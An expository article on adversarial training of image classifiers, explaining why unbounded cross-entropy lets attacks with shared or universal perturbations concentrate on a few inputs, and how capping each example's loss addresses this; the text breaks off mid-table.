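# Bounded loss functions in adversarial training against untargeted attacks

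## Adversarial training, untargeted attacks and shared perturbations

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning classifier harder to fool. An algorithm alters the training inputs slightly, searching for the changes that most worsen the model's predictions, and the model then learns from the altered inputs with their correct labels. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists this method as one of three kinds of defence that have withstood strong attacks, along with randomised smoothing (taking the most likely prediction over noisy copies of an input) and formal verification. Adversarial training usually reduces accuracy on unaltered data somewhat, and it slows training because the algorithm has to compute new alterations throughout.

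The algorithm searches for harmful alterations using a loss function, which measures how wrong the model is on an input. Cross-entropy, the usual choice, has no upper limit, unlike a bounded loss function. The difference matters most when a single alteration must fool the model on many inputs, because an attacker can then raise the average cross-entropy through a few extreme errors instead of many ordinary ones.

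### Logits, probabilities and losses

A classifier takes an input $x$, say a photograph, and computes one raw score for each of $K$ classes. These scores are the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}$$

The model predicts the class with the highest logit. If $y$ is the true class, the 0-1 loss is 1 when the prediction differs from $y$ and 0 when it matches, so that its average over a data set is the error rate. Cross-entropy is $-\log p_y$, with the natural logarithm. Suppose that a model sorts pictures into cat, dog and truck, and that the picture shows a cat:

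| Case | Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Probability of cat | Cross-entropy | 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2, 1, 0 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Mild error | 1, 1.5, 0 | 0.33 | 1.10 | 1 |
| Confident error | −4, 6, 0 | 0.00005 | 10.0 | 1 |

Both errors count equally towards the error rate, but the cross-entropy loss is about nine times as large for the confident error as for the mild one. The loss keeps growing as the predicted probability of the true class falls towards zero.

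Models are trained on cross-entropy instead of the 0-1 loss because the 0-1 loss is flat almost everywhere and jumps where the prediction changes, so gradient methods can't minimize it. Cross-entropy is a surrogate loss, a smooth function used in place of the 0-1 loss. In *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, Robey, Pappas and colleagues (2023) explain that this substitution is justified in ordinary training because a surrogate is an upper bound on the 0-1 loss, so reducing its average also lowers an upper bound on the error rate. Cross-entropy has to be divided by $\log 2$ to give such a bound. When a prediction is wrong, the true class has a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ and the rescaled loss is at least 1. If the rescaled loss averages 0.1, the model errs on at most 10% of the data.

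### The attacker's step and the model's step

The standard formulation of adversarial training comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. With $\theta$ for the model's weights, $\mathcal{D}$ for the distribution of the data and $L$ for the loss, it reads

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

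The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the perturbation $\delta$ that raises the loss most for a given input. The set $\mathcal{S}$ limits the allowed perturbations, commonly to those that change no pixel by more than $\varepsilon$. The outer minimisation is the training. In practice, the algorithm alternates between the two. For each mini-batch, it perturbs the inputs with the current weights held fixed, then updates the weights on the perturbed inputs as in ordinary training.

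Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, and the usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random perturbation inside $\mathcal{S}$ and repeats

$$\delta^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{\mathcal{S}}\Big[\delta^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta^{(k)}, y)\big)\Big]$$

Suppose pixel values range from 0 to 255, the limit is $\varepsilon = 8$ and the step size is $\alpha = 2$. The current perturbation adds 7 to one pixel and subtracts 3 from another, and brightening either pixel would raise the loss. The gradient is positive at both pixels, so the step adds 2 to each, which gives +9 and −1. The projection $\Pi_{\mathcal{S}}$ reduces the +9 to +8 and leaves the −1 unchanged. Because the update uses only the sign of the gradient, a pixel with a weak influence on the loss moves as far as one with a strong influence.

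Mądry and colleagues had good grounds for relying on PGD. They ran it from 100,000 random starting points on each of five images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would find much higher losses. Against the strongest attacks in their tests, their networks kept more than 89% accuracy on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 46% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. However, the loss they measured in the restarts was cross-entropy, which can be high even when the network classifies an image correctly.

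Robey and colleagues object to using the same loss for training and for the attack. Minimising an upper bound on the error drives the error down, but maximising the bound may not cause an error, because the bound can rise while the error stays at zero. Their counterexample, with ten classes, runs roughly as follows. One perturbation leaves the true class at a probability of 0.11, one other class at 0.09 and the remaining eight at 0.10, so the prediction is still right and the cross-entropy is 2.21. Another leaves the true class at 0.49 and a single rival at 0.51, so the prediction is wrong but the cross-entropy is only 0.71. An attacker maximising cross-entropy would choose the first perturbation, which fails. The numbers are contrived and don't show how often PGD faces such a choice on a real network, but they do show that maximising cross-entropy isn't guaranteed to find an error when one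 exists.

The attack loss, which the attacker maximises to compute a perturbation, can be chosen separately from the training loss, which is minimised by updating the weights. *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training* (Mummadi, Brox and Metzen, 2018) therefore gives them separate symbols, $L_{adv}$ and $L$. One can change the attack loss and still update the weights with ordinary cross-entropy.

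### Untargeted and targeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives one wrong answer that the attacker chose beforehand, the class $t$. Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, set out the usual objectives for both. Under a fixed limit on the perturbation, and with cross-entropy as the loss, these become

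$$\text{untargeted:}\;\; \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\, -\log p_y(x+\delta) \qquad\qquad \text{targeted:}\;\; \min_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\, -\log p_t(x+\delta)$$

Turning untargeted PGD into targeted PGD takes two edits: put $t$ in place of $y$, and subtract the step instead of adding it.

A targeted attacker minimizes the cross-entropy loss on a chosen class, which cannot go below zero, while an untargeted attacker maximizes the loss on the true class, which has no upper limit. Raising the probability of the chosen class from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the targeted attacker's loss by 0.59, going from 0.9 to 0.99 lowers it by about 0.10, and any further increase can lower it by only 0.01. For the untargeted attacker, every tenfold cut in the probability of the true class raises the loss by 2.30. In a ten-class problem, a cut from 0.5 to 0.05 guarantees a wrong answer. A cut from 0.0005 to 0.00005 raises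 the loss by the same amount, even though the answer was already wrong.

A targeted objective is not necessarily bounded above. In *Adversarial camera stickers*, Li, Schmidt and Kolter (2019) maximise $-\log p_y + \log p_t$, which raises the cross-entropy loss on the true class $y$ and lowers it on the chosen class $t$. The softmax denominators cancel, leaving the difference between the two logits, $z_t - z_y$, which can grow indefinitely.

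### One perturbation for many inputs

In the min-max formula every input receives a perturbation of its own. A universal perturbation is a single perturbation that fools the model on most inputs, including inputs the attacker has never seen. To relate the two settings, Mummadi and colleagues define three risks, each an average loss under a different kind of attacker:

$$\rho_{exp} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[L(\theta,x,y)\big]$$

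$$\rho_{adv} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

$$\rho_{uni} = \max_{\delta\in\mathcal{S}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\big[L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\big]$$

The expected risk $\rho_{exp}$ involves no attacker. For the adversarial risk $\rho_{adv}$ the attacker sees each input and then picks the worst perturbation for it. For the universal risk $\rho_{uni}$ the attacker picks one perturbation, and the average over inputs comes afterwards. ($\mathbb{E}_{x,y}$ is the average over inputs and labels drawn from $\mathcal{D}$.)

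If $\mathcal{S}$ contains the zero perturbation, then $\rho_{exp} \le \rho_{uni} \le \rho_{adv}$. The first inequality holds because a universal attacker can choose the zero perturbation. The second holds because an attacker who can perturb each input separately can also apply the best universal perturbation to all of them, and so can achieve a loss of at least $\rho_{uni}$.

The three risks can differ widely. Suppose the data consist of one cat picture and one dog picture, both classified correctly, and the attacker has two perturbations besides zero, $a$, which fools the model only on the cat, and $b$, which fools it only on the dog. Under the 0-1 loss, the expected risk is 0, the universal risk is 0.5 and the adversarial risk is 1. This ordering holds for any loss, provided that all three risks use the same one and the maxima are exact. PGD finds only a lower bound on a risk, so a weak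 attack can put the measured values in the wrong order.

Ordinary adversarial training, with one perturbation per input, therefore already defends against universal perturbations of the same size, because it reduces an upper bound on the universal risk. But this bound may be loose. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, note that universal perturbations for ImageNet, a large photograph collection, typically reach a size of $\varepsilon = 10$, while perturbations made for a single image often do considerable damage at $\varepsilon = 2$. They could not train a model on ImageNet to withstand per-input attacks at the larger size. A defender concerned only with universal perturbations would be training against a much stronger attack than the one they face, and losing accuracy on clean inputs as a result.

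Computing a new universal perturbation for every mini-batch would be too slow, so Mummadi and colleagues use a shared perturbation, a single perturbation computed for a given group of inputs, such as part of a mini-batch, that need not work on any others. Its risk lies between the universal and the adversarial risk, and merging pairs of groups into larger ones can only lower this risk or leave it unchanged. The attacker runs PGD as before, but uses the gradient of the attack loss averaged over the group, so the one small perturbation is a compromise among all the inputs in the group.

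### Who could use a universal perturbation

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, first showed that such perturbations exist for large image classifiers. They looked for a vector $v$ within a size limit for which the predicted label of $x+v$ differs from that of $x$ on most images. Using 10,000 ImageNet training images and allowing each pixel to change by at most 10, they changed the predicted label on 77.8% to 93.7% of the 50,000 validation images, depending on the network. The perturbation computed for one network, VGG-19, also changed more than half of the labels on each of the five others. Their algorithm went through the images one at a time and added to $v$ the smallest change that pushed each across the decision boundary, without maximising a loss. Faster methods, like that of Shafahi and colleagues, introduced the unbounded loss by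 climbing the gradient of the average cross-entropy.

Universal perturbations are practical because the attacker computes them in advance and then only has to add them to each input. To tailor a perturbation to each input, the attacker must see the input and run an optimisation before the model receives it. The survey *Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (Chaubey, Agrawal and colleagues, 2020) also lists versions for text classification, speech recognition and image retrieval. Mummadi and colleagues assume an attacker who has full knowledge of the network and its weights, and a sample of data from the same distribution as the future inputs, but cannot see the future inputs themselves.

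A camera lens suits such an attack because anything on it affects every picture. Li and colleagues printed a pattern of small dots on a mostly transparent sticker and fixed it over a lens, so that the dots appeared as faint blurs in the image. In tests on real video with five pairs of true and target classes, the classifier predicted the target class 52% of the time on average, and its accuracy fell to 27%. Each sticker was designed for one class of object, such as computer keyboards, so the experiment shows that a single perturbation can work across images of one class, but not across all classes.

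He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, argue that anyone who inspects the camera would find a sticker, so they use a small scratch instead. When a headlight or a bright reflection catches the scratch, a streak appears across the image. On recorded driving scenes, the streak made models that estimate distance from a single camera place vehicles up to 32% too close or up to 36% too far away. The streak moves with the light, so the change to the image varies, whereas the definition of $\rho_{uni}$ assumes a constant change. But the attacker faces much the same constraint, because one scratch, fixed in advance, has to work across many frames.

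Semantic segmentation, in which a model assigns a class to every pixel, is a second setting where one perturbation must change many decisions. Metzen, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations Against Semantic Image Segmentation*, found universal noise that deletes all pedestrians from a model's output and leaves the rest mostly unchanged, which could matter to an automatic braking system. Even when attacking a single image, the attacker has only one perturbation to change the classifications of all its pixels. A street scene of 1,024 by 512 pixels, the size Mummadi and colleagues used, has 524,288 of them.

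## How an unbounded loss concentrates an attack on a few inputs

Researchers usually compute one perturbation for many inputs by maximising the average loss over those inputs. Shafahi and colleagues and Mummadi and colleagues both did so in 2018, and Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization*, still describe mini-batch training on this objective as the common approach. Both 2018 groups also warned that the average cross-entropy can be high even when the perturbation fools hardly any inputs.

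### Competition for one perturbation

The size limit on a perturbation restricts how much it can raise the loss, and the change that raises the loss most on one image usually differs from the change that raises it most on another. Mummadi and colleagues call this "competition" between the data points.

The street scenes suggest why the best perturbation differs from image to image. A perturbation computed for a single image adds structure from some other scene and weakens existing structure, such as the edges of a windowsill. The next image has edges in other places, so weakening them takes a different perturbation. One perturbation can't erase the edges of arbitrarily many images, even if the attacker knows all the images beforehand.

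Images would compete under any loss, because a perturbation of limited size may be unable to fool them all, but the loss determines which compromise the attacker prefers. Cross-entropy has no upper limit, so a very confident error on one image can outweigh correct answers on several others. Mummadi and colleagues describe a "winner-takes-all tendency", in which the perturbation produces highly confident errors on some images and leaves the rest correctly classified. Shafahi and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a perturbation that fools a single image drives the average loss to infinity. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2023) give the same warning in *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation*. All three groups respond by capping each example's loss.

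The infinite case is an idealisation. A trained network has finite weights and its inputs have limited pixel values, so its logits, and therefore its loss, are finite. But even a finite loss can lead the attacker to make the wrong choice.

### Ten images and two perturbations

Suppose that the same perturbation is applied to ten images from a ten-class problem, and that two candidates are within the size limit. Candidate A lowers the true-class probability of two images to $10^{-9}$ and leaves the other eight at 0.9. Candidate B lowers the true-class probability of all ten images to 0.1, and some other class is more probable in each.

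| | Option A | Option B |
|---|---|---|
| True-class probability, two images | $10^{-9}$ | 0.1 |
| True-class probability, eight images | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Loss on each of the two | 20.72 | 2.30 |
| Loss on each of the eight | 0.11 | 2.30 |
| Mean cross-entropy | 4.23 | 2.30 |
| Images fooled | 2 | 10 |

An attacker who maximises the mean cross-entropy picks option A, although option B fools five times as many images. Under the 0-1 loss, option A would score 0.2 and option B would score 1.

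Option A has the higher mean once the true-class probability on each of the two images falls below about $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$, a loss of 11.1 per image, so the probability doesn't have to be as extreme as $10^{-9}$. The confident error in the cat, dog and truck example, with logits of −4 and 6, had a loss of 10.0, so a slightly wider gap between logits is enough.

Outweighing option B with a single image is much harder. In a group of ten, with the other nine images left at 0.9, that image's true-class probability would have to fall below about $2.6 \times 10^{-10}$. In a group of 64, the largest that Mummadi and colleagues used on CIFAR-10, it would have to fall to roughly $10^{-61}$. The threshold for a fixed share of the images doesn't change with group size, so a fifth of the images at $1.5 \times 10^{-5}$ outweighs option B in a group of ten or ten thousand. The realistic danger in large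 groups is therefore an attack that concentrates on a minority of the inputs, while a single dominant image is mostly a problem in small groups.

The example also shows how averaging weakens the link between loss and error. If a ten-class model classifies an image correctly, the true class has a probability of at least 0.1, so the loss is at most $\log 10 \approx 2.30$. A loss above 2.30 on a single image therefore guarantees an error, but a mean loss above 2.30 over ten images guarantees only that at least one is misclassified. Robey and colleagues conclude that an attacker should maximise a lower bound on the error instead of the loss, so that a high value guarantees errors.

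Option A produces a poor set of examples for adversarial training. The model still classifies eight of the ten perturbed images correctly and with high confidence, so it learns little from those eight, and the weakness that option B would have exposed remains.

A poor choice of perturbation also distorts measurements of robustness. Mummadi and colleagues measure robustness as the smallest perturbation size at which an attack causes errors on 75% of inputs. They find that size by binary search, testing a smaller size if the attack reaches 75% and a larger one if it doesn't. If an attack stalls at 20% because it keeps raising the loss on the same few images, the search moves to larger sizes, and the model appears more robust than it is.

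### The weight of each input in the gradient

The attacker in the example compares two finished perturbations, but PGD takes small steps along the gradient. Whether PGD ends up near option A therefore depends on how much each input contributes to that gradient.

Written in terms of the logits, the cross-entropy loss is $-z_y + \log \sum_j \exp(z_j)$. Its derivative with respect to the logit of class $k$ is

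$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - [k = y],$$

where $[k=y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for every other class. The gradient is thus the vector of probabilities minus the one-hot label, which is a vector with a 1 in the position of the true class and zeros elsewhere. For the three cases of the cat picture, with the classes in the order cat, dog, truck, it comes to:

| Case | Cross-entropy | Gradient with respect to the logits | Length |
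|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.41 | (−0.33, 0.24, 0.09) | 0.42 |
| Mild error | 1.10 | (−0.67, 0.55, 0.12) | 0.87 |
| Confident error | 10.0 | (−1.00, 1.00, 0.00) | 1.41 |

From the mild error to the confident one, the loss grows ninefold, but the gradient grows by only about 60%. It can't grow much further, because its length never exceeds $\sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$. The trouble with cross-entropy is that the gradient stays close to its maximum length on inputs that the attack has already fooled, while it is close to zero on inputs that the model classifies correctly with high confidence.

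Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, state this as a pair of bounds. Their subject is the many pixels of one image, but the algebra is the same for many images. With $K$ classes,

$$\frac{K}{K-1}(1-p_y)^2 \;\le\; \|\nabla_z L\|^2 \;\le\; (1-p_y)^2 + (1-p_y).$$

The true class contributes $(1-p_y)^2$ to the squared length, and the other classes contribute the sum of their squared probabilities. That sum is smallest when the remaining probability is spread evenly over the $K-1$ wrong classes, which gives the lower bound. Croce and colleagues derive the upper bound by noting that the square of a probability is never larger than the probability itself. Both bounds rise steadily as $p_y$ falls towards zero.

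The upper bound is loose for confident correct answers. The sum of squares is largest when one rival class holds all of the remaining probability, and it then equals $(1-p_y)^2$, so the length of the gradient is at most $\sqrt{2}\,(1-p_y)$. The lower bound is a multiple of $1-p_y$ too, which makes $1-p_y$ a good measure of an input's weight. For ten classes:

| True-class probability | Loss | Lower bound on length | Upper bound (Croce and colleagues) | Tighter upper bound | Relative weight |
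|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.100 | 0.014 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.71 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 1.04 | 1.40 | 1.40 | 99 |

An input that the attack has already fooled, with a true-class probability of 0.01, has about 99 times the weight of an input that the model still gets right at 0.99. The exact ratio lies between 74 and 133, depending on how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. A borderline input at 0.5 has about half the weight of the fooled one, so cross-entropy gives little weight only to the inputs that are hardest to fool.

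The cross-entropy gradient weight keeps rising as the true-class probability falls, though only from 0.99 to nearly 1 as the probability drops from 0.01 to $10^{-9}$. Each further unit of distance between the logits therefore adds nearly one unit of loss. A bounded loss can't maintain this slope indefinitely, so its gradient must eventually shrink as the model becomes more confident in the wrong class.

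These weights are only one of two factors in the gradient that PGD uses. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to a perturbation shared by $n$ inputs is

$$\nabla_\delta \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial z_{ik}}\;\nabla_{\delta}\, z_{ik},$$

where $z_{ik}$ is the logit of class $k$ for input $i$. The second factor measures how strongly the logits respond to a change in the pixels, and it varies from input to input. An image with very responsive logits can count for a lot in spite of a small weight. The ratio of 99 to 1 holds for inputs whose logits respond equally strongly.

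Under that assumption, an attack drifts towards option A. Suppose it starts with eight images at a true-class probability of 0.99 and two borderline images at 0.5. The two borderline images have a combined weight of 1.0 and the other eight have a combined weight of 0.08, so the borderline pair accounts for 93% of the total weight. A few steps later, the model misclassifies both borderline images, and the attack has pushed their true-class probabilities down to 0.01. It can gain no more errors from them, yet their share of the total weight has risen to 96%.

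The drift can correct itself. If the same steps also lower the correct-class probability of the other eight images from 0.99 to 0.9, the weight of each rises tenfold, to 0.1. Whether this happens depends on how much a change that lowers the probability for the two images also lowers it for the other eight.

PGD moves each pixel by the sign of the gradient, which cancels the weights only when each input has its own perturbation. For a shared perturbation, as in the update rule that Liu and colleagues give, the attack averages the gradients over the batch before taking the sign. Suppose brightening a pixel would raise the loss on the two fooled images and lower it on the eight others. With a weight of 0.99 for each fooled image and 0.01 for each of the others, the two contribute +1.98 to the sum and the eight contribute −0.08. The sum is positive, so the attack brightens the pixel by a full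 step, although darkening it would have helped the attack on eight of the ten images.

Liu and colleagues also measured how similar successive gradients were in direction, using the cosine of the angle between them. The similarity was low with small batches and higher with larger ones. This pattern is consistent with different images calling for different changes, but also with ordinary sampling noise.

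*Adversarial Attack Generation Empowered by Min-Max Optimization* (2019) gives more direct evidence that averaging sacrifices some images. It split 10,000 test images into random groups of equal size and used one perturbation for each group. One attack maximised the average of the losses. The other adjusted a weight for each image as it ran, which let it fool "hard" images on which the averaging attack failed. With five images in a group, adjusting the weights improved the rate at which the attack fooled every image in a group by 42.63% on MNIST and 35.21% on CIFAR-10. In one MNIST example, the image with a large weight was a clear, boldly written character.

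The comparison does not isolate the effect of an unbounded loss. Even an attacker who maximised the plain error rate might give up one hard image to fool the other four, and would then fail on the group as a whole. The result does show that a different perturbation of the same kind could often fool images that an attack maximising an average did not.

### When the problem arises

The competition needs a shared perturbation. If every input has its own, the maximisation splits into separate problems:

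$$\max_{\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i) \;=\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i}\, L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i).$$

When each image has its own perturbation, an extreme error on one image doesn't weaken the attack on the others. Small weights don't weaken it either, because the attack applies the sign function to each image's gradient separately, so a gradient 99 times shorter produces a step of the same size. Ordinary adversarial training therefore avoids this problem, though cross-entropy can still mislead an attack on a single input, as Robey and colleagues showed with a counterexample. The problem can appear when two or more inputs share a perturbation, or when one image contains many pixels to misclassify.

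A targeted attack that minimises $-\log p_t$ also largely avoids this concentration, without any change to the loss. The loss cannot fall below zero, so the attacker has little left to gain from an image whose target class already has a high probability. The gradient with respect to the logits has the same form as before, with $t$ in place of $y$, and the weight of an input becomes $1-p_t$. The weight is therefore 0.01 for an image on which the attack has succeeded with $p_t = 0.99$, and 0.99 for an image still at $p_t = 0.01$.

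Mummadi and colleagues therefore did not cap the loss in their targeted attacks. These attacks searched for a single perturbation that would make a segmentation model output one fixed street scene, whatever the input image. They counted an attack as successful when, on average, 95% of the pixels matched that scene. Against an undefended model, the attack succeeded with changes of about 20 on the 0 to 255 scale. They didn't repeat the targeted attack with a cap, so the result shows that an uncapped targeted attack can work, but not whether a cap would have made any difference.

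The targeted loss is bounded below but not above, so an image that the perturbation can't push towards the target keeps a high loss and a weight near 1, and the attacker may waste effort on it. Some targeted attacks don't have the lower bound either. Li and colleagues maximised a logit difference for their camera stickers, which can keep growing on images where the sticker already fools the classifier.

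Competition may also be weak because a single pattern overrides almost every image. Mummadi and colleagues found that under an untargeted universal perturbation, their undefended ImageNet model assigned nearly all images to the same wrong class. Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) offer an explanation in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. They compared a network's logits for an image alone, a universal perturbation alone, and the sum of the two. The logits for the sum correlated more strongly with the perturbation's logits than with the image's. They concluded that a universal perturbation contains strong features of its own, and that the images act like background noise. The effect was weaker for untargeted perturbations than for targeted ones, and their illustrations use one randomly chosen image on one network, VGG-19.

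If one pattern works on nearly every image, a step that raises the loss on the images with large weights also raises it on the others, so the attacker doesn't have to choose between a few extreme errors and many ordinary ones. The high success rates on undefended networks fit this account. Liu and colleagues changed the predicted label on 92% to 98% of ImageNet validation images, depending on the network, but they had capped the loss, so we can't tell from their figures how an uncapped attack would have done.

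Mummadi and colleagues found that universal perturbations spread the predictions of their adversarially trained models over many more classes than those of undefended models. A perturbation that sends different images to different wrong classes is probably closer to a compromise than to a single dominant pattern. If so, competition matters more as a model becomes more robust, and an attack loss that was adequate at the start of training may become inadequate later.

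### How the fault shows in practice

The clearest symptom is a mean attack loss that keeps rising while the share of fooled inputs stands still. Matyasko, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *TsallisPGD*, describe it for pixels. A few pixels with extremely small true-class probabilities can dominate the mean, so that a better value of the objective may largely reflect further progress on pixels that were already wrong. An invented log of an attack on the ten images, on its way to option A, would look like this:

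| True-class probability of the two fooled images | Mean loss | Median loss | Images fooled | Share of total loss from the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.11 | 2 | 92% |
| 0.0001 | 1.93 | 0.11 | 2 | 96% |
| $10^{-9}$ | 4.23 | 0.11 | 2 | 98% |

Someone who looked only at the mean would think the attack had become four times as strong. The median and the number of fooled images show that nothing had changed for the other eight images. Recording both at every attack step takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes the logits for every input anyway.

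A histogram of the per-example losses shows the same fault. In option A it has a tall bar near 0.1 and two isolated values near 20. On a real batch, it has a large mass of low losses and a long, thin tail to the right. Reference lines at $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ and $\log K$, which is 2.30 for ten classes and 6.91 for a thousand, make the plot easier to read. The prediction is always correct below $\log 2$ and always wrong above $\log K$, and it could be either in between. In an attack that is working well, the bulk of the distribution moves to the right as the steps proceed. In a concentrated attack, most losses stay below $\log 2$ and only the tail gets longer.

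A long tail of losses is harmless on its own. An attack that fools 95% of the inputs has little left to gain, even if some of their losses are enormous. A flat share of fooled inputs isn't conclusive either. If the mean loss is also flat, the attack may have converged, or the step size may be wrong. Even a rising mean, a flat share and a growing tail together don't prove that a better perturbation exists, because the remaining inputs may be impossible to fool with a perturbation of that size. One can test this by rerunning the attack from the same starting point with a bounded loss and counting the fooled inputs. If the count rises, the unbounded loss was limiting the attack.

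The same problem can arise when choosing among several runs. Attackers often restart PGD from different random points and keep the perturbation with the highest loss. If one run ended at option A and another at option B, this rule would discard the perturbation that fools all ten images. Ranking the perturbations by how many inputs they fool avoids this mistake, even when the gradients are computed from cross-entropy.

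## Capping each example's loss and choosing the cap

Counting fooled inputs helps an attacker choose between finished perturbations, but PGD still follows the gradient of an unbounded loss while it computes them. Shafahi and colleagues and Mummadi and colleagues proposed the same change to the loss at about the same time. In the attack, they replace the cross-entropy $L$ with

$$L_{adv}(\theta, x, y) = \min\big(L(\theta, x, y),\; \kappa\big)$$

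The capped loss equals cross-entropy when cross-entropy is below a constant $\kappa$ (Shafahi and colleagues write $\beta$), and equals $\kappa$ otherwise. An attacker can therefore gain at most $\kappa$ from any one input, and gains nothing by pushing the true-class probability below $e^{-\kappa}$.

One attack step on a group of inputs that share the perturbation `delta` becomes:

```
losses = cross_entropy(model(x + delta), y)   # one loss per input
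capped = minimum(losses, cap)                 # cap each loss separately
g      = gradient of mean(capped) with respect to delta
delta  = project(delta + step_size * sign(g))
```

Only the second line is new.

The attack must cap each example's loss before averaging. If it caps the group's mean loss instead, the gradient is unchanged while the mean is below the cap and zero once the mean is above it, so on a fixed group the attack follows the same path as it would without a cap and only stops earlier. This mistake is easy to make because PyTorch's cross-entropy function averages over the batch by default. Setting `reduction='none'` returns a separate loss for each example.

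With the cap in the right place, an input whose loss exceeds it adds nothing to the gradient, since a flat function has no slope. An input below the cap keeps its old weight of $1-p_y$:

| True-class probability | Loss | Weight, no cap | Weight, cap 1.61 | Weight, cap 2.30 | Weight, cap 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
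| 0.15 | 1.90 | 0.85 | 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 | 0 | 0 | 0.99 |
| 0.00001 | 11.5 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the attack that starts with eight images at a true-class probability of 0.99 and two at 0.5, the two had 96% of the total weight once their probabilities fell to 0.01. Under a cap of 1.61, they would have no weight, and the other eight images would determine the next step. Under a cap of 9, the two would keep their 96% until their probabilities fell to about 0.0001. If the perturbation is too small to push them that far, this cap has no effect.

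### The ten images with a cap

In the ten-image example, option A fools two images with extreme confidence and option B fools all ten mildly. Different caps give these mean losses:

| Cap | Option A | Option B | Attacker's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.23 | 2.30 | A |
| 12 | 2.48 | 2.30 | A |
| 9 | 1.88 | 2.30 | B |
| 1.61 | 0.41 | 1.61 | B |

A cap reverses the choice only if it is below 11.1, the loss per image at which option A first overtook option B. Caps of 9 and 1.61 therefore reverse it, but a cap of 12 does not.

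The lower cap also reverses the choice more reliably. Under a cap of 9, option B leads by only 22%. If option A fooled three images instead of two, its capped mean would be 2.77, and the attacker would again prefer it to fooling all ten. With the other images left at 0.9, an attack outscores option B by driving a quarter of the images to a cap of 9, but under a cap of 1.61 it would have to drive all of them to the cap.

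### The reference point log K

The model always misclassifies an input whose loss exceeds $\log K$, because the true class then has a probability below $1/K$ while the wrong classes average more than that. Therefore, $\log K$ is the lowest cap that keeps every correctly classified input contributing to the attack's gradient.

| Classes | $\log K$ | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | CIFAR-10 |
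| 100 | 4.61 | ImageNet-100, a selection of ImageNet classes |
| 200 | 5.30 | The ImageNet subset that Mummadi and colleagues used |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | ImageNet |

Mummadi and colleagues set $\kappa = -\log 0.2 \approx 1.61$, so pushing the true-class probability below 0.2 does not increase the attack's objective. This cap is lower than $\log K$ even for ten classes. Suppose the true class has a probability of 0.19 and each of the nine others has 0.09. The model classifies the image correctly, but the loss is 1.66, which is above the cap, so the attack gains nothing from raising it further. Such cases may be rare, because a correct prediction with a probability below 0.2 requires at least five other classes to share the remaining probability without any of them exceeding the true class. When an attack succeeds, one wrong class often takes most of the probability, and the model misclassifies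 the image well before the true-class probability falls to 0.2. Correct predictions below 0.2 are most likely with models that spread their predictions widely, as models with many similar classes may do.

Shafahi and colleagues used a cap of $\beta = 9$ on ImageNet, which is about 2 above $\log K$. The attack therefore keeps raising each image's loss past the point where an error is certain, until the true class's probability falls to 0.00012.

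A third group, Liang, Liang and colleagues, capped the loss while working on a different problem, attacking one image at a time with a general-purpose solver for constrained optimisation that they call PWCF. *Optimization for Robustness Evaluation beyond ℓp Metrics* (2022) caps cross-entropy at 10, noting that this exceeds $\log K$ for any data set with up to $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) classes. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) lowers the cap to $\log K$, which is 2.3 for CIFAR-10 and 4.6 for ImageNet-100.

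One way to compare these values is to ask how many barely wrong answers one very confident error can be worth. A wrong answer has a loss of at least $\log 2 \approx 0.69$, and a confident one now has a loss of at most $\kappa$, so the highest possible exchange rate is $\kappa / \log 2$:

| Source | Cap | True-class probability at the cap | Barely wrong answers worth one error at the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
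| Mummadi and colleagues | 1.61 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
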